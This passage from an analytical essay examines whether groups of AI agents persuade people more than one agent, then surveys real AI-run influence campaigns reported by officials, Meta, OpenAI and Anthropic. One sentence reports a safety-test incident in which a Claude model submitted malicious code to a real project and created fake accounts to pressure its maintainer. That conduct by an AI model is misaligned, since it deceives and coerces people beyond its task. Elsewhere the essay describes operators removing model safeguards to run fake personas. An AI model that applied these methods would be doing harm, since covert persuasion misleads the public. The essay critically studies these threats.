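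This is a fair point, but the calculation rests on assumptions that favor the persuader. It treats a one-point shift as real when it could be due to chance, and it applies a result for an unfamiliar policy to a public campaign, where more people would already have made up their minds. It also assumes that no rival is pushing the other way. Advertising and canvassing also have small average effects and sometimes decide elections. Covert AI persuasion would be another influence of roughly that size, which is worth preventing but falls far short of control over public opinion.

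Persuasive conversations may also become more common. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that American campaigns were using AI to exchange texts with voters, sometimes to persuade them. A campaign that sends the first message no longer needs the voter to bring up politics, although it still needs a reply. If enough people reply, the sceptics' case will weaken even without more persuasive models.

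Tadepalli's observation that nobody has seen AI persuasion work outside experiments also deserves some weight, since campaigns and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to try it. But a successful covert operation would be hard to detect, and a shift of a point or less would be hard to separate from everything else that moves opinion. The sceptics' case also doesn't cover every danger. In another article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon dismisses the idea that AI is about to skew election results but worries that it could steadily erode trust in institutions.

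### The field experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether the sceptics are right about groups, researchers would need an experiment as long as the UBI one, but with several AI agents. They could set up a discussion site for volunteers who agree in advance that some accounts may be AI and may try to persuade them, but who don't learn which ones until the end. Getting this consent would avoid the worst fault of the Zurich experiment. But the warning might make people more suspicious than they are on an ordinary site, so the result would probably understate what a fully covert group could do.

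The researchers would then randomly assign whole communities to have no persuasive agents, one persuasive account, or several accounts that divide the same arguments and total number of words among them. They would assign communities instead of individuals because members talk to each other, so an agent's influence could otherwise spread to the comparison group. Because the arguments and word count would be the same, comparing communities with one account to those with several would show whether the number of speakers makes a difference.

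The site should run for months and record which posts people open. Surveys should ask members for their own opinions and for their estimates of what other members think, since a synthetic consensus is supposed to work by changing those estimates. A final survey some months after the agents leave would show whether any change lasted, and real donations or public turnout records would show whether it affected behaviour.

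Such an experiment would have to be large. With 2,566 respondents, Velez and colleagues' estimate had a standard error of 0.018, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance. To detect an effect of 0.034 reliably, researchers need a standard error of about 0.012. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that requires about

2,566 × (0.018 / 0.012)² ≈ 5,800 people

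for each comparison, and more when whole communities are assigned together.

If one account barely moved opinion and several moved it no further, the sceptics' case would extend to swarms, at least for persuasion. But the results for lone assistants would no longer be very reassuring if several accounts had a lasting effect many times larger than a single account's.

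## Whether several agents persuade more than one

Nobody has yet run such a field experiment, so the evidence on whether the number of agents matters comes from short sessions in which people talk to agents on a screen. Three experiments compared a group of agents with a single agent. Others kept the group the same size and varied how many members disagreed with the person, or mixed agents and people in different proportions. These experiments suggest that a few agents who agree with each other can persuade better than one, at least on some questions, but that adding more does little.

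### One, three or five agents with the same arguments

In the experiment that comes closest to answering this question, Song and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with one, three or five agents about whether self-driving cars belong on public roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. The researchers had written the arguments in advance, and GPT-4 added only short replies, such as a question about the participant's last message. People learned from an introduction how many AI agents they would meet.

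Before and after the conversations, participants rated five statements on each topic from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). The researchers then worked out how far each person had moved towards the agents:

opinion change = rating after − rating before, if the agents supported the statement

opinion change = rating before − rating after, if the agents opposed it

Suppose someone's average rating of self-driving cars falls from 4.6 to 4.0 after a conversation with agents that oppose them. The opinion change is 4.6 − 4.0 = 0.6, which is positive because the person moved towards the agents' position. If the rating had risen to 5.0, the opinion change would have been −0.4.

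A second formula measures polarisation, meaning how far an opinion lies from the middle of the scale, which is 3.5:

change in polarisation = |rating after − 3.5| − |rating before − 3.5|

For the person whose rating fell from 4.6 to 4.0, this gives 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6, so their opinion became less extreme.

People who heard arguments from three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.509 points towards the agents' position on average. Those who heard the same arguments from one agent moved 0.161 points away, a shift small enough to be due to chance. Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did.

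When the agents took the participant's side, their number made no significant difference to opinion change. Polarisation rose by 0.252 points with one agent, 0.132 with three and 0.580 with five. The figure for one agent did not differ significantly from either of the others, so NUS Computing overstates the result when it says that more agents lead to stronger polarisation.

The polarisation result is also puzzling. When agents agree with someone, the two formulas give different numbers only if that person crosses the midpoint. Someone who drops from 4.5 to 2 has moved 2.5 points away from agents that agreed with them, yet counts as 0.5 points more polarised. Part of the result may therefore come from a few people who changed sides, or from the different statistical tests used for the two measures. Either way, this is weak evidence that agents harden the opinions of people who already agree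 with them.

Participants also described what had influenced them. The first row of the table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale, and the other rows come from written answers that the researchers sorted into categories.

| | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt normative influence when the agents disagreed | 2.94 | 3.85 | 3.75 |
| Reported some change of opinion when the agents disagreed | 18% | 29% | 37% |
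| Found the opposing arguments accurate and convincing | 32% | 27% | 36% |
| Felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |

Normative influence rose with more agents, but even the larger groups' averages stayed below 4, the middle of the scale, and most people felt little pressure. Informational influence did not differ significantly between the groups, regardless of the topic or whether the agents agreed. Song and colleagues conclude that a group of agents influences people by making them want to fit in, and that people do not treat the agents' agreement as evidence, perhaps because they assume that all the agents draw on the same data.

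The questionnaire can't establish that, though it would be a sensible way to treat copies. One of the statements meant to measure informational influence was "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)". A person could agree with that because they took the agents' opinions as evidence or because they felt awkward disagreeing. With about 30 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference.

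### How much the result can bear

The difference in opinion change between three agents and one is 0.67 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations. That is large, but the margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.1 points. With groups this size and answers this varied, a difference has to reach nearly half a point to be statistically significant. Small experiments therefore tend to find either no effect or one that looks bigger than it is, and a repeat with more people would probably give a smaller figure.

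The effect also appeared on only one of the two topics, violent video games, where opinions in the three-agent group moved 0.327 points towards the agents' position and those in the one-agent group moved 0.219 points away from it. On self-driving cars, the number of agents made no detectable difference.

The researchers made many comparisons, which increases the risk that some will look significant by chance. They divided the data in four ways (each topic, agents that agreed, agents that disagreed) and tested four measures on each, for a total of 16 tests, not counting comparisons between pairs of groups. If the number of agents had no effect, a difference in opinion change as large as either of the two significant ones would occur by chance about 2% or 3% of the time. A strict correction for four tests would require 1.25%, so neither would pass. The results for normative influence are stronger,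 and two of the four would pass. This correction is rather harsh because the four divisions reuse the same answers, but it shows that the significance of some results depends on how the tests are corrected.

Participants in the five-agent group were younger, averaging about 32 years old compared with 38 or 39 in the other groups, and younger people in the experiment tended to be more easily influenced. In the five-agent group, each additional year of age was associated with 0.035 points less felt pressure on the first topic. If the same held in the other groups, age would explain about 0.23 of the 0.70 points by which the five-agent group exceeded the one-agent group. The age difference should also have made five agents look more persuasive, so it is a little more surprising that they did not persuade people more than one agent did.

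Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the sample as 94 in its introduction but 93 in its description of the participants, where the three groups add up to 93. The education figures add up to 94, as do the counts of written answers, which put 33 people in the three-agent group instead of 32. A difference of one person would hardly matter, but the paper also reports identical averages for normative influence, to three decimal places, for agents that agreed and agents that disagreed, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The results also do not support the paper's warning that less educated people are especially open to influence from several agents, because education was related to felt pressure only in the single-agent group.

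Song and colleagues attribute the weaker result for five agents to reactance, but they did not measure reactance or find that five agents changed opinions significantly less than three. More people in the five-agent group than in the three-agent group said their opinion had changed, which is the opposite of what reactance would produce. It is therefore unclear whether five agents are less persuasive than three.

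Only agents in a group could praise each other's points, so the number of speakers was not quite the only thing that varied, either. This display of unity may explain the advantage of three agents, and an operator could perhaps also create it with one agent that cites absent supporters.

The single agent was also a poor persuader. It moved opinions slightly the wrong way, whereas a single chatbot in the large British trials moved them substantially. The agent here had a fixed list of fairly ordinary points, such as that the cars let you relax while they drive. Extra speakers may help when the arguments are weak and add little when a capable model answers each person's objections. They may equally add to a strong case, but we can't tell from this experiment.

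The same team got a clearer result with five agents. In *The More, the Stronger?*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had people discuss two paintings with either one agent or five, and people's opinions moved significantly further with five. Groups may persuade most easily on matters of taste, where there is no right answer and people have little to defend. The researchers suggest that the effect also depends on what people already think, whether the agents' comments seem authentic and how well the agents' tastes match the person's own. This isn't an independent replication, because all five researchers from the first experiment worked on it. It also had no group of three agents, so we can't tell whether the extra two made a difference.

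### Agreement matters more than headcount

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) later made an independent comparison of the same three group sizes on a different kind of task. They gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered before and after reading the advice. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

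Unlike the agents in the discussions about cars and video games, these advisers had no opinion to promote, and they often disagreed. Three advisers helped people more than one did on two of the tasks. Final accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and the gain on the dating task was similar. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

How much people relied on the advisers depended on whether the advisers agreed, but not consistently on how many there were. The table shows how often people who first disagreed with the advice switched to it. Where three advisers were split, "the advice" means the majority's answer.

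| Prediction | One adviser | Three advisers, unanimous | Three advisers, split two to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 43% | 63% | 35% |

An operator who scripts a group will normally make it unanimous, so the first two columns are the relevant comparison for persuasion. On all three tasks, people gave way to three unanimous advisers much more often than to one. Averaging the unanimous and split cases hides most of this difference.

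The comparison overstates the effect of unanimity, though, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign whether the advisers agreed. Different models tend to agree on easy cases, where the advice is usually right and people have good reason to take it. But people also followed unanimous advice when it was wrong. In the income task, those who started with the correct answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60% of the time when one of the three agreed with them. Asch's subjects were also more likely to resist a mistaken majority when they had an ally.

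Participants' comments suggest that both kinds of influence were at work. One person who kept meeting opposing views wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", while another "felt I had to go along". The first person treated agreement among AI systems as evidence, which people in the discussions about cars and video games supposedly did not do. The advisers here had learned from different samples of the data, so their agreement carried some information, but a scripted group can appear to agree in the same way without providing any.

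### Questions of fact and questions of value

Lee and Lee tested whether the kind of question matters. Their 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, each talked with three GPT-4o agents about one statement of fact, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one matter of values or preference, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Half of the factual statements were true. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the conversation and again after each of four rounds of messages.

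The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The spreading-dissent condition began like the minority condition, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

Lee and Lee's main finding concerns how far people moved in either direction. A person who goes from +20 to −10 has moved 30 points, and so has one who goes from +20 to +50, but only the first has moved towards the opposing side. The table separates the two directions, and a negative number means that people ended up more convinced of their original view. The figures are averages over the four rounds, derived from the statistical models that Lee and Lee publish.

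| Condition | Facts: distance moved | Facts: net shift towards the opposing side | Values: distance moved | Values: net shift towards the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents oppose | 31 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| One agent opposes | 24 | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| Opposition spreads | 18 | 3 | 11 | −5 |

On questions of fact, a unanimous majority moved people's answers furthest. After every round, it moved them significantly further than spreading dissent did, and after the last two rounds, further than a lone opponent did. On questions of value, people moved about 11 points however the agents were arranged.

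The majority seems to have unsettled people, but it was no better than a lone opponent at winning them over. The net shift on facts was 12 points with three opponents and 13 with one, and the conditions did not differ reliably on this measure. More people switched sides at least once with three opponents (46%) than with one (26%), but that difference could be due to chance.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) helps to explain why. It describes the same experiment, with the same 127 people and ethics-review number, so it doesn't count as further evidence of an effect. It sorts participants' accounts into three paths. Some people moved towards the agents' view, often because they had been unsure and the agents gave them something they could check. Others wavered. A third group became surer of their first answer, often because the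 agents sounded repetitive or scripted and they suspected coordinated pressure. People in the minority condition sometimes dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and gave more attention to the one that didn't.

The experiment had no group with a single agent, so it can't show whether three agents persuade more than one. Three opponents also make more opposing arguments than one, and the experiment didn't equalise the amount of text. On factual questions, some participants may have changed their minds because they learned a fact, such as that koalas are not bears, rather than because they conformed. The agents always opposed the participant, so they argued for the truth whenever the participant was wrong.

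These results fit those of Song and colleagues in one respect. Three agents had an effect on opinions about whether violent games make young people violent, which is largely a factual question. The number of agents made no difference to opinions about whether to allow self-driving cars, which depends more on values, such as how much risk is acceptable. With only two topics, this pattern could easily be coincidence, and the paintings are an obvious counterexample.

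The two teams' explanations are harder to reconcile. If people gave way mainly to avoid standing out, their answers to questions of value should have been the easiest to change, because no facts would keep them from agreeing. Lee and Lee found the opposite, and their participants also reported less outward compliance on questions of value. A likely explanation is that people feel social pressure from a group of agents on almost any subject, but it changes their answers mostly when they are unsure of the facts. Nobody has tested this directly yet.

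### Influence without any attempt to persuade

Several agents can also influence someone who never faces them as a group. In the shape-describing experiment in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, each of the 24 players in a game met a new, randomly chosen partner in every round. Players knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones. The agents' prompt contained the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as possible, but no instruction to persuade anyone. Players earned points by writing descriptions similar to their partner's.

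Three agents among 21 people made the final descriptions 8% more alike than in a group without agents. The group with three agents settled on human-style scenes, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When agents made up one-third or half of the group, they disrupted agreement, and at three-quarters their own style took over, so the group listed triangles and squares. People in that group used the final description but agreed with it less than people in the group with three agents did. This looks like compliance, which the experiment rewarded with money, since each player's earnings depended on matching their partner.

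The agents had this influence because they started out with similar wording and changed it less than people did. In groups that were one-third agents, telling the agents to stick to their own wording reduced agreement further but gave them more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. Agents told to imitate their partners had less influence. A smaller, weaker model, which could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, lost most of its influence. Moscovici thought that human minorities also depend on consistency for their influence.

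Someone running covert accounts might not need to present a crowd all at once. A person who hears the same phrase from one stranger after another may come to treat it as normal, although no single conversation involves any pressure. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because it had one group for each proportion of agents. Players influence one another, so a group of 24 is closer to one observation than to 24. The group with three-quarters agents included only six people, and no one in the experiment had strong feelings about the shape.

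The same objection applies more strongly to a newer experiment on how opinions spread. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) arranged 25 positions in a five-by-five grid and filled them with statements for and against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. A new participant at each position read the statements from neighbouring positions, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. This happened eight times. One grid had only people, one had equal numbers of people and agents running on Grok, and a further set of grids had only agents.

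The researchers coded each statement as +1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against) and used the variance of these numbers as a measure of polarisation. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. With 14 statements for and 11 against, the mean is 3 / 25 = 0.12 and the variance is

1 − 0.12² ≈ 0.99.

By the end it had fallen to 0.45 in the human grid and 0.20 in the mixed one, where no statements against the claim remained. The grids with only agents averaged 0.36.

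Gaubert and colleagues ran the human grid and the mixed grid only once each and call their results preliminary, so we can't yet conclude that agents help people to agree or that they squeeze out one side. Their 21 runs with only agents typically differed from one another by about 0.3, more than the gap of 0.25 between the human and mixed grids. Participants were also guessing what a group would accept instead of giving their own opinion, so nobody knows whether any of them changed their mind about red meat.

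One result from this experiment comes from repeated runs. Grids of agents told to give their own opinion ended at 0.57, while those told to look for what the group would accept ended at 0.36. How far a group of agents converges therefore depends partly on its operator's instructions.

### Whether it helps to know that the agents are AI

In both experiments by Song and colleagues on persuasive groups, the speakers were AI agents. The introduction to the one on cars and video games told people this, and their opinions still shifted. The researchers conclude that a group that openly consists of AI can influence people, so hidden accounts and false information are not the only dangers. The participants in Japan also knew that their advisers were AI, yet they gave up correct answers when all three advisers disagreed with them.

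Knowing that a partner is an AI may still weaken its influence. After the shape-describing game, players looked back at some of their partners' descriptions, guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the wording. On a five-point scale, they were 0.46 points less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, after the researchers adjusted for how similar the descriptions were. The six people in the group that was three-quarters agents did not show this reluctance. It is uncertain whether thinking a partner was an AI caused the reluctance, since players may have guessed "AI" because they disliked a description.

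Tsuchiya and Baba gave another 88 people three advisers that were made to seem more human, but on average this changed neither people's performance nor the pressure they felt. Research on robots is also mixed. In one experiment cited by Sasaki and Inaba, watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. This suggests that interactions between artificial speakers can influence people even when nobody takes the speakers for human.

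None of these experiments told some people that a group was AI and others that the same group was human, so they can't measure how much knowing that a group is AI protects people from persuasion. The protection clearly isn't complete, which agrees with Costello and colleagues' finding that a single chatbot remained nearly as persuasive after a warning about its purpose.

Telling people that one operator scripted all the agents might protect them better. The people who resisted the agents in Lee and Lee's study had often begun to doubt that the agents were independent. One thought the agreement looked scripted and asked, "why is no one raising a counterpoint?" Others found the agreement reassuring. A notice might make such doubt more common, but researchers have not yet tried one.

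### What more agents add, and how to find out

Three agents that agree are probably somewhat more persuasive than one, and the gain is likely to be larger for people who are unsure of the facts. The size of the gain is unknown, since the only direct estimate for a contested public question comes from about 60 people and one topic. Nobody has shown that five agents persuade more than three, though the painting study leaves the possibility open. People do feel more pressure from a group than from a single agent, but they can feel it without changing their minds.

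An operator can use more agents to reinforce good arguments, but adding agents probably won't make up for weak ones. Agreement among the agents matters more than their number, and it becomes much less persuasive when one speaker dissents or the speakers begin to sound rehearsed.

A better laboratory experiment could settle most of this at much lower cost than a field experiment. An independent team would repeat the comparison of one, three and five agents, with the same arguments and the same total number of words, on perhaps ten questions of fact and ten of value. A current model should write the arguments, so that the single agent is persuasive enough for a fair comparison. Two more groups of three agents would help explain any advantage of several agents over one. In one group, the agents would not praise each other or mention that they agree. In the other, a notice would tell people that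 one operator had scripted all three.

The sample would have to be far larger than before. As a rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.73, the size found with three agents, that is

16 / 0.73² ≈ 30 people,

which is what Song and colleagues had. For a more realistic effect of 0.2 it is

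16 / 0.2² = 400 people,

or 2,000 for the five groups. The researchers should announce in advance which comparison will decide the matter, and should ask participants for their opinions again a month later, in private and with no agents present. If three agents still came out ahead of one by then, the extra speakers would have changed what people believe. If the advantage had gone, it would have been mostly a matter of getting along with the group for the length of a chat.

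## What groups of agents have done outside the laboratory

Operators have already used groups of AI agents on social media, but these campaigns have left much less evidence than an experiment would. In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run campaigns with very little human involvement. The operators used Chinese open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. In most cases they switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

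American officials said this was one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. People who knew about the campaigns called them crude. The officials spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't easily check their claims. Meta partly supports their account in that its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a section on AI-enabled influence operations, and Frenkel and colleagues quote the company as saying that AI now sits within systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention".

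### The Iranian and Israeli campaigns

The Iranian campaign targeted Americans. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times report, the campaign's accounts posed as ordinary people in big cities, shared memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

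That figure probably refers to a network that Meta removed. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) describes four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, whose supposed owners included students, activists and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram profiles. If this is the same network, one of the most worrying campaigns in the Times report had only 35 accounts on Meta's platforms, and each Instagram profile had an average of at least

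79,400 / 31 ≈ 2,600 followers.

Some of those followers may have been fake too, and others may never have seen a post. The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 might have reached about 32 million people, roughly 400 times as many, but researchers detected no effect on opinions.

Descriptions of one of the Israeli campaigns conflict. An American security official said that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group, had used agents to create thousands of accounts. The accounts replied to posts about the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The firm's co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied that it runs influence campaigns. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI* (2026), he said IntelEye was researching how people could misuse poorly protected models. He said the firm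 had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, and handed them to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agents left comments to boost engagement, without much success.

In both versions, agents ran the accounts, but the versions differ on whether the agents also opened them, which is one of the steps that made these campaigns seem new. Sellek has an obvious reason to downplay what happened. Posting on both sides would be consistent with a test, as he says, but also with an operator trying to inflame the argument.

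### Levels of autonomy

The Times report may be consistent with the October 2026 paper on Africa, in which Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. Agents can do a lot of work without being autonomous in the paper's sense.

The paper describes four levels of system. At the first, people use models to write posts. At the second, people direct personas. At the third, agents adapt to feedback, and at the fourth they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The paper judges a system by how many agents it has, how well they coordinate, and to what extent they keep an identity and memory, adapt, and divide tasks among themselves.

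Running unattended isn't enough to put a campaign at the third level, which requires adaptation. Adaptation is hard to confirm from outside, because an agent that changes its message after reading the replies looks much like one whose operator has changed its instructions.

The campaigns in the Times report fall somewhere between the second and third levels. Their agents opened accounts and coordinated messages with little help, and Meta's use of the word "adapt" suggests the third level. But the behaviour the officials described, such as tagging journalists and replying to posts about an election, doesn't require agents to learn from results.

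An agent can also invent supporters without any operator planning it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

### What AI companies found on their own systems

Companies that sell access to their models can catch some campaigns while the operators are still preparing them. In most of the cases these companies have published, people did much of the work.

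A Chinese operation that OpenAI described in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had the largest staff. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials*, it involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts and models that ran on the operators' own computers. Its staff forged American county court papers to get posts removed. They also coordinated mass abusive complaints to get accounts banned, a form of synthetic consensus aimed at moderators instead of readers.

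OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which operators, probably in China, asked ChatGPT for posts against American data centres, written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that they asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms. The headline of Wolens's article, *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, describes the campaign's achievements as "basically nothing". OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in linking opposition to them with a foreign government, but a campaign that achieved so little can hardly explain that opposition.

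Agents had more discretion in a commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025. It ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for paying clients. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* reports that the operators used Claude to make decisions for the accounts as well as write their posts. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that the operators put lasting relationships ahead of posts that spread quickly, which Anthropic's researchers thought made the service harder to detect.

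Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more influence operations, which the company chose because they were notable rather than typical. Anthropic traced one to a French advertising agency that ran about 70 invented local news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the sites' output. The agency's software rewrote real news stories, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences.

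Anthropic traced another operation to a technology company in Istanbul that sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform combined census and voting data to target all 222 constituencies, and made its fake accounts look established before using them.

A third network, of about 300 supposed influencers, attacked the Muslim Brotherhood. Anthropic linked the network with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. An internal document called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". The operators evidently understood that agreement is more persuasive when it seems to come from people who don't know each other.

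In the most personal deception, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by one real activist. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. It kept memory files between sessions and could continue producing content without a person directing each one, but a committee still approved material.

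In Bangladesh, one person automated much of a fake news business with a program that prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. A Kenyan operator ordered posts in batches of 50 and told the model to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. Many of the posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator also used this method to advertise shops.

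The table places these cases on the ladder. The levels are inferences from the published descriptions, not ratings by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues.

| Case | Fake accounts | What software did with little human help | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian network, 2026 | 35 on Meta's platforms, if the two descriptions match | Opened accounts, posted and coordinated messages | 2 to 3 |
| IntelEye | About 1,000 in working order, according to the firm | Ran accounts and commented on posts | 2 to 3 |
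| Commercial service, 2025 | More than 100 | Wrote posts and made some decisions for accounts | 2 to 3 |
| Chinese state-linked operation | Thousands | Unclear, as hundreds of staff took part | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 | Prepared accounts and inflated engagement | 2 |
| French network | About 320 | Rewrote and published articles | 2 |
| Emirati network | About 300 | Produced material from standing instructions | 2 |
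| Iranian opposition group | Not stated | Chatted as a real person and kept memories | 2 |
| Data centre campaign | Not stated | Drafted posts | 1 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Not stated | Wrote stories and queued videos | 1 |
| Kenyan posts | Not stated | Drafted posts | 1 |

The Bangladeshi operation needed very little supervision, but it ranks lowest because its program repeated a fixed routine. No case reaches the fourth level.

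### Output and effect

These operators had no trouble producing material. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says whether they influence public opinion remains an open question.

Anthropic found that most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement. The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew hardly any response. Anthropic compares operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign has spread. A Category One campaign stays within one community on one platform. Because the scale measures spread, a campaign can reach a higher category without persuading anyone. Anthropic put the Kenyan posts in Category One and the French and Malaysian networks in Category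 Two. It put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that carried them.

One operation reached Category Four without many fake accounts. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that broadcast the material daily, and local news outlets picked it up. Across the nine cases, state media achieved the widest genuine reach, so a state that already has a radio station may gain little from adding more fake accounts. Other operators have also used existing outlets to reach audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers an Iranian campaign that planted articles and posted comments in bulk, and Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*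 examines one of the invented journalists behind the articles.

Figures from X also suggest that numbers alone achieve little. In Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, the contractor analysed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts from 2024 to 2026. It found that the operators were not flooding the platform with cheap text, but using AI for images and translation and making accounts behave more like people. The typical fake account received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts, according to a summary by HEAL Security. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year did far better, with tens of thousands of real followers and 17 to 22 engagements per post. At the lowest rate, a thousand typical accounts that each posted once would receive

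1,000 / 50 = 20 engagements

between them, about as many as one post from a single successful account.

But engagement may be the wrong way to measure the effect of synthetic consensus. Someone who sees 20 similar comments can conclude that most people share that view, without liking or answering any of them. Operators also fake engagement. Anthropic saw a request on the Malaysian platform for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. To measure influence, researchers would have to ask readers what they think and what they believe others think. The Zurich researchers at least counted Reddit users who said their views had changed, but Anthropic's nine cases include no comparable measure.

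Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research by Wack and colleagues on a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This is limited evidence that the campaign could publish more without readers trusting it less, but it doesn't show that the extra articles changed opinions.

A campaign can also succeed without changing opinions. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents research by Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and others on a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. The researchers followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches, because Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. Search data show whether a story has caught people's attention outside the accounts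 that spread it, though people who search for a rumour don't necessarily believe it.

### What investigators may have missed

Investigators often found these campaigns because the operators made mistakes that more careful operators would have avoided. The French network's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their employers in conversations with Claude.

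The known cases can therefore make campaigns look cruder than they are. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose for illustration that investigators catch 90% of crude campaigns and only 10% of skilful ones. If there were 100 of each, investigators would know of 90 crude campaigns and 10 skilful ones, and might conclude that nine in ten campaigns are crude when only half are.

Each company also sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic can watch operators prepare one on Claude, but it has to rely on other people's data once the posts go out. No AI company can shut down an open model that operators run on their own hardware, as Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told the Times. OpenAI learned about the large Chinese operation from an account that used ChatGPT to edit the operation's status reports, and might otherwise have missed it.

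The engagement figures are low partly because the companies shut operations down. Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience, so we can't tell how well they would have done otherwise.

Operators' own documents can reveal campaigns that companies miss. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked files which suggest that GoLaxy, a technology company based in China, has used generative AI for campaigns aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. Such files can show what a company intended or sold, but they are unreliable evidence of results because sellers exaggerate. The Istanbul company, for example, described its product as "military-grade", but Anthropic found no evidence that its campaign had reached genuine communities.

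Successful campaigns may have gone undetected, but that possibility isn't evidence that they exist, because it would remain whatever investigators had found. A campaign that changed many minds would probably have to reach many people, giving investigators more chances to notice it. A campaign that moved a close vote by half a point might go undetected. The known cases are therefore better evidence against large hidden successes than against small ones.

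Platforms could make a first estimate of how many networks they miss by closely examining a random sample of accounts, much as tax authorities audit some returns at random, and comparing the results with the networks they already knew about. The estimate would still leave out agents good enough to pass a close examination.

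## Whether well-meant groups of agents can offset hostile ones

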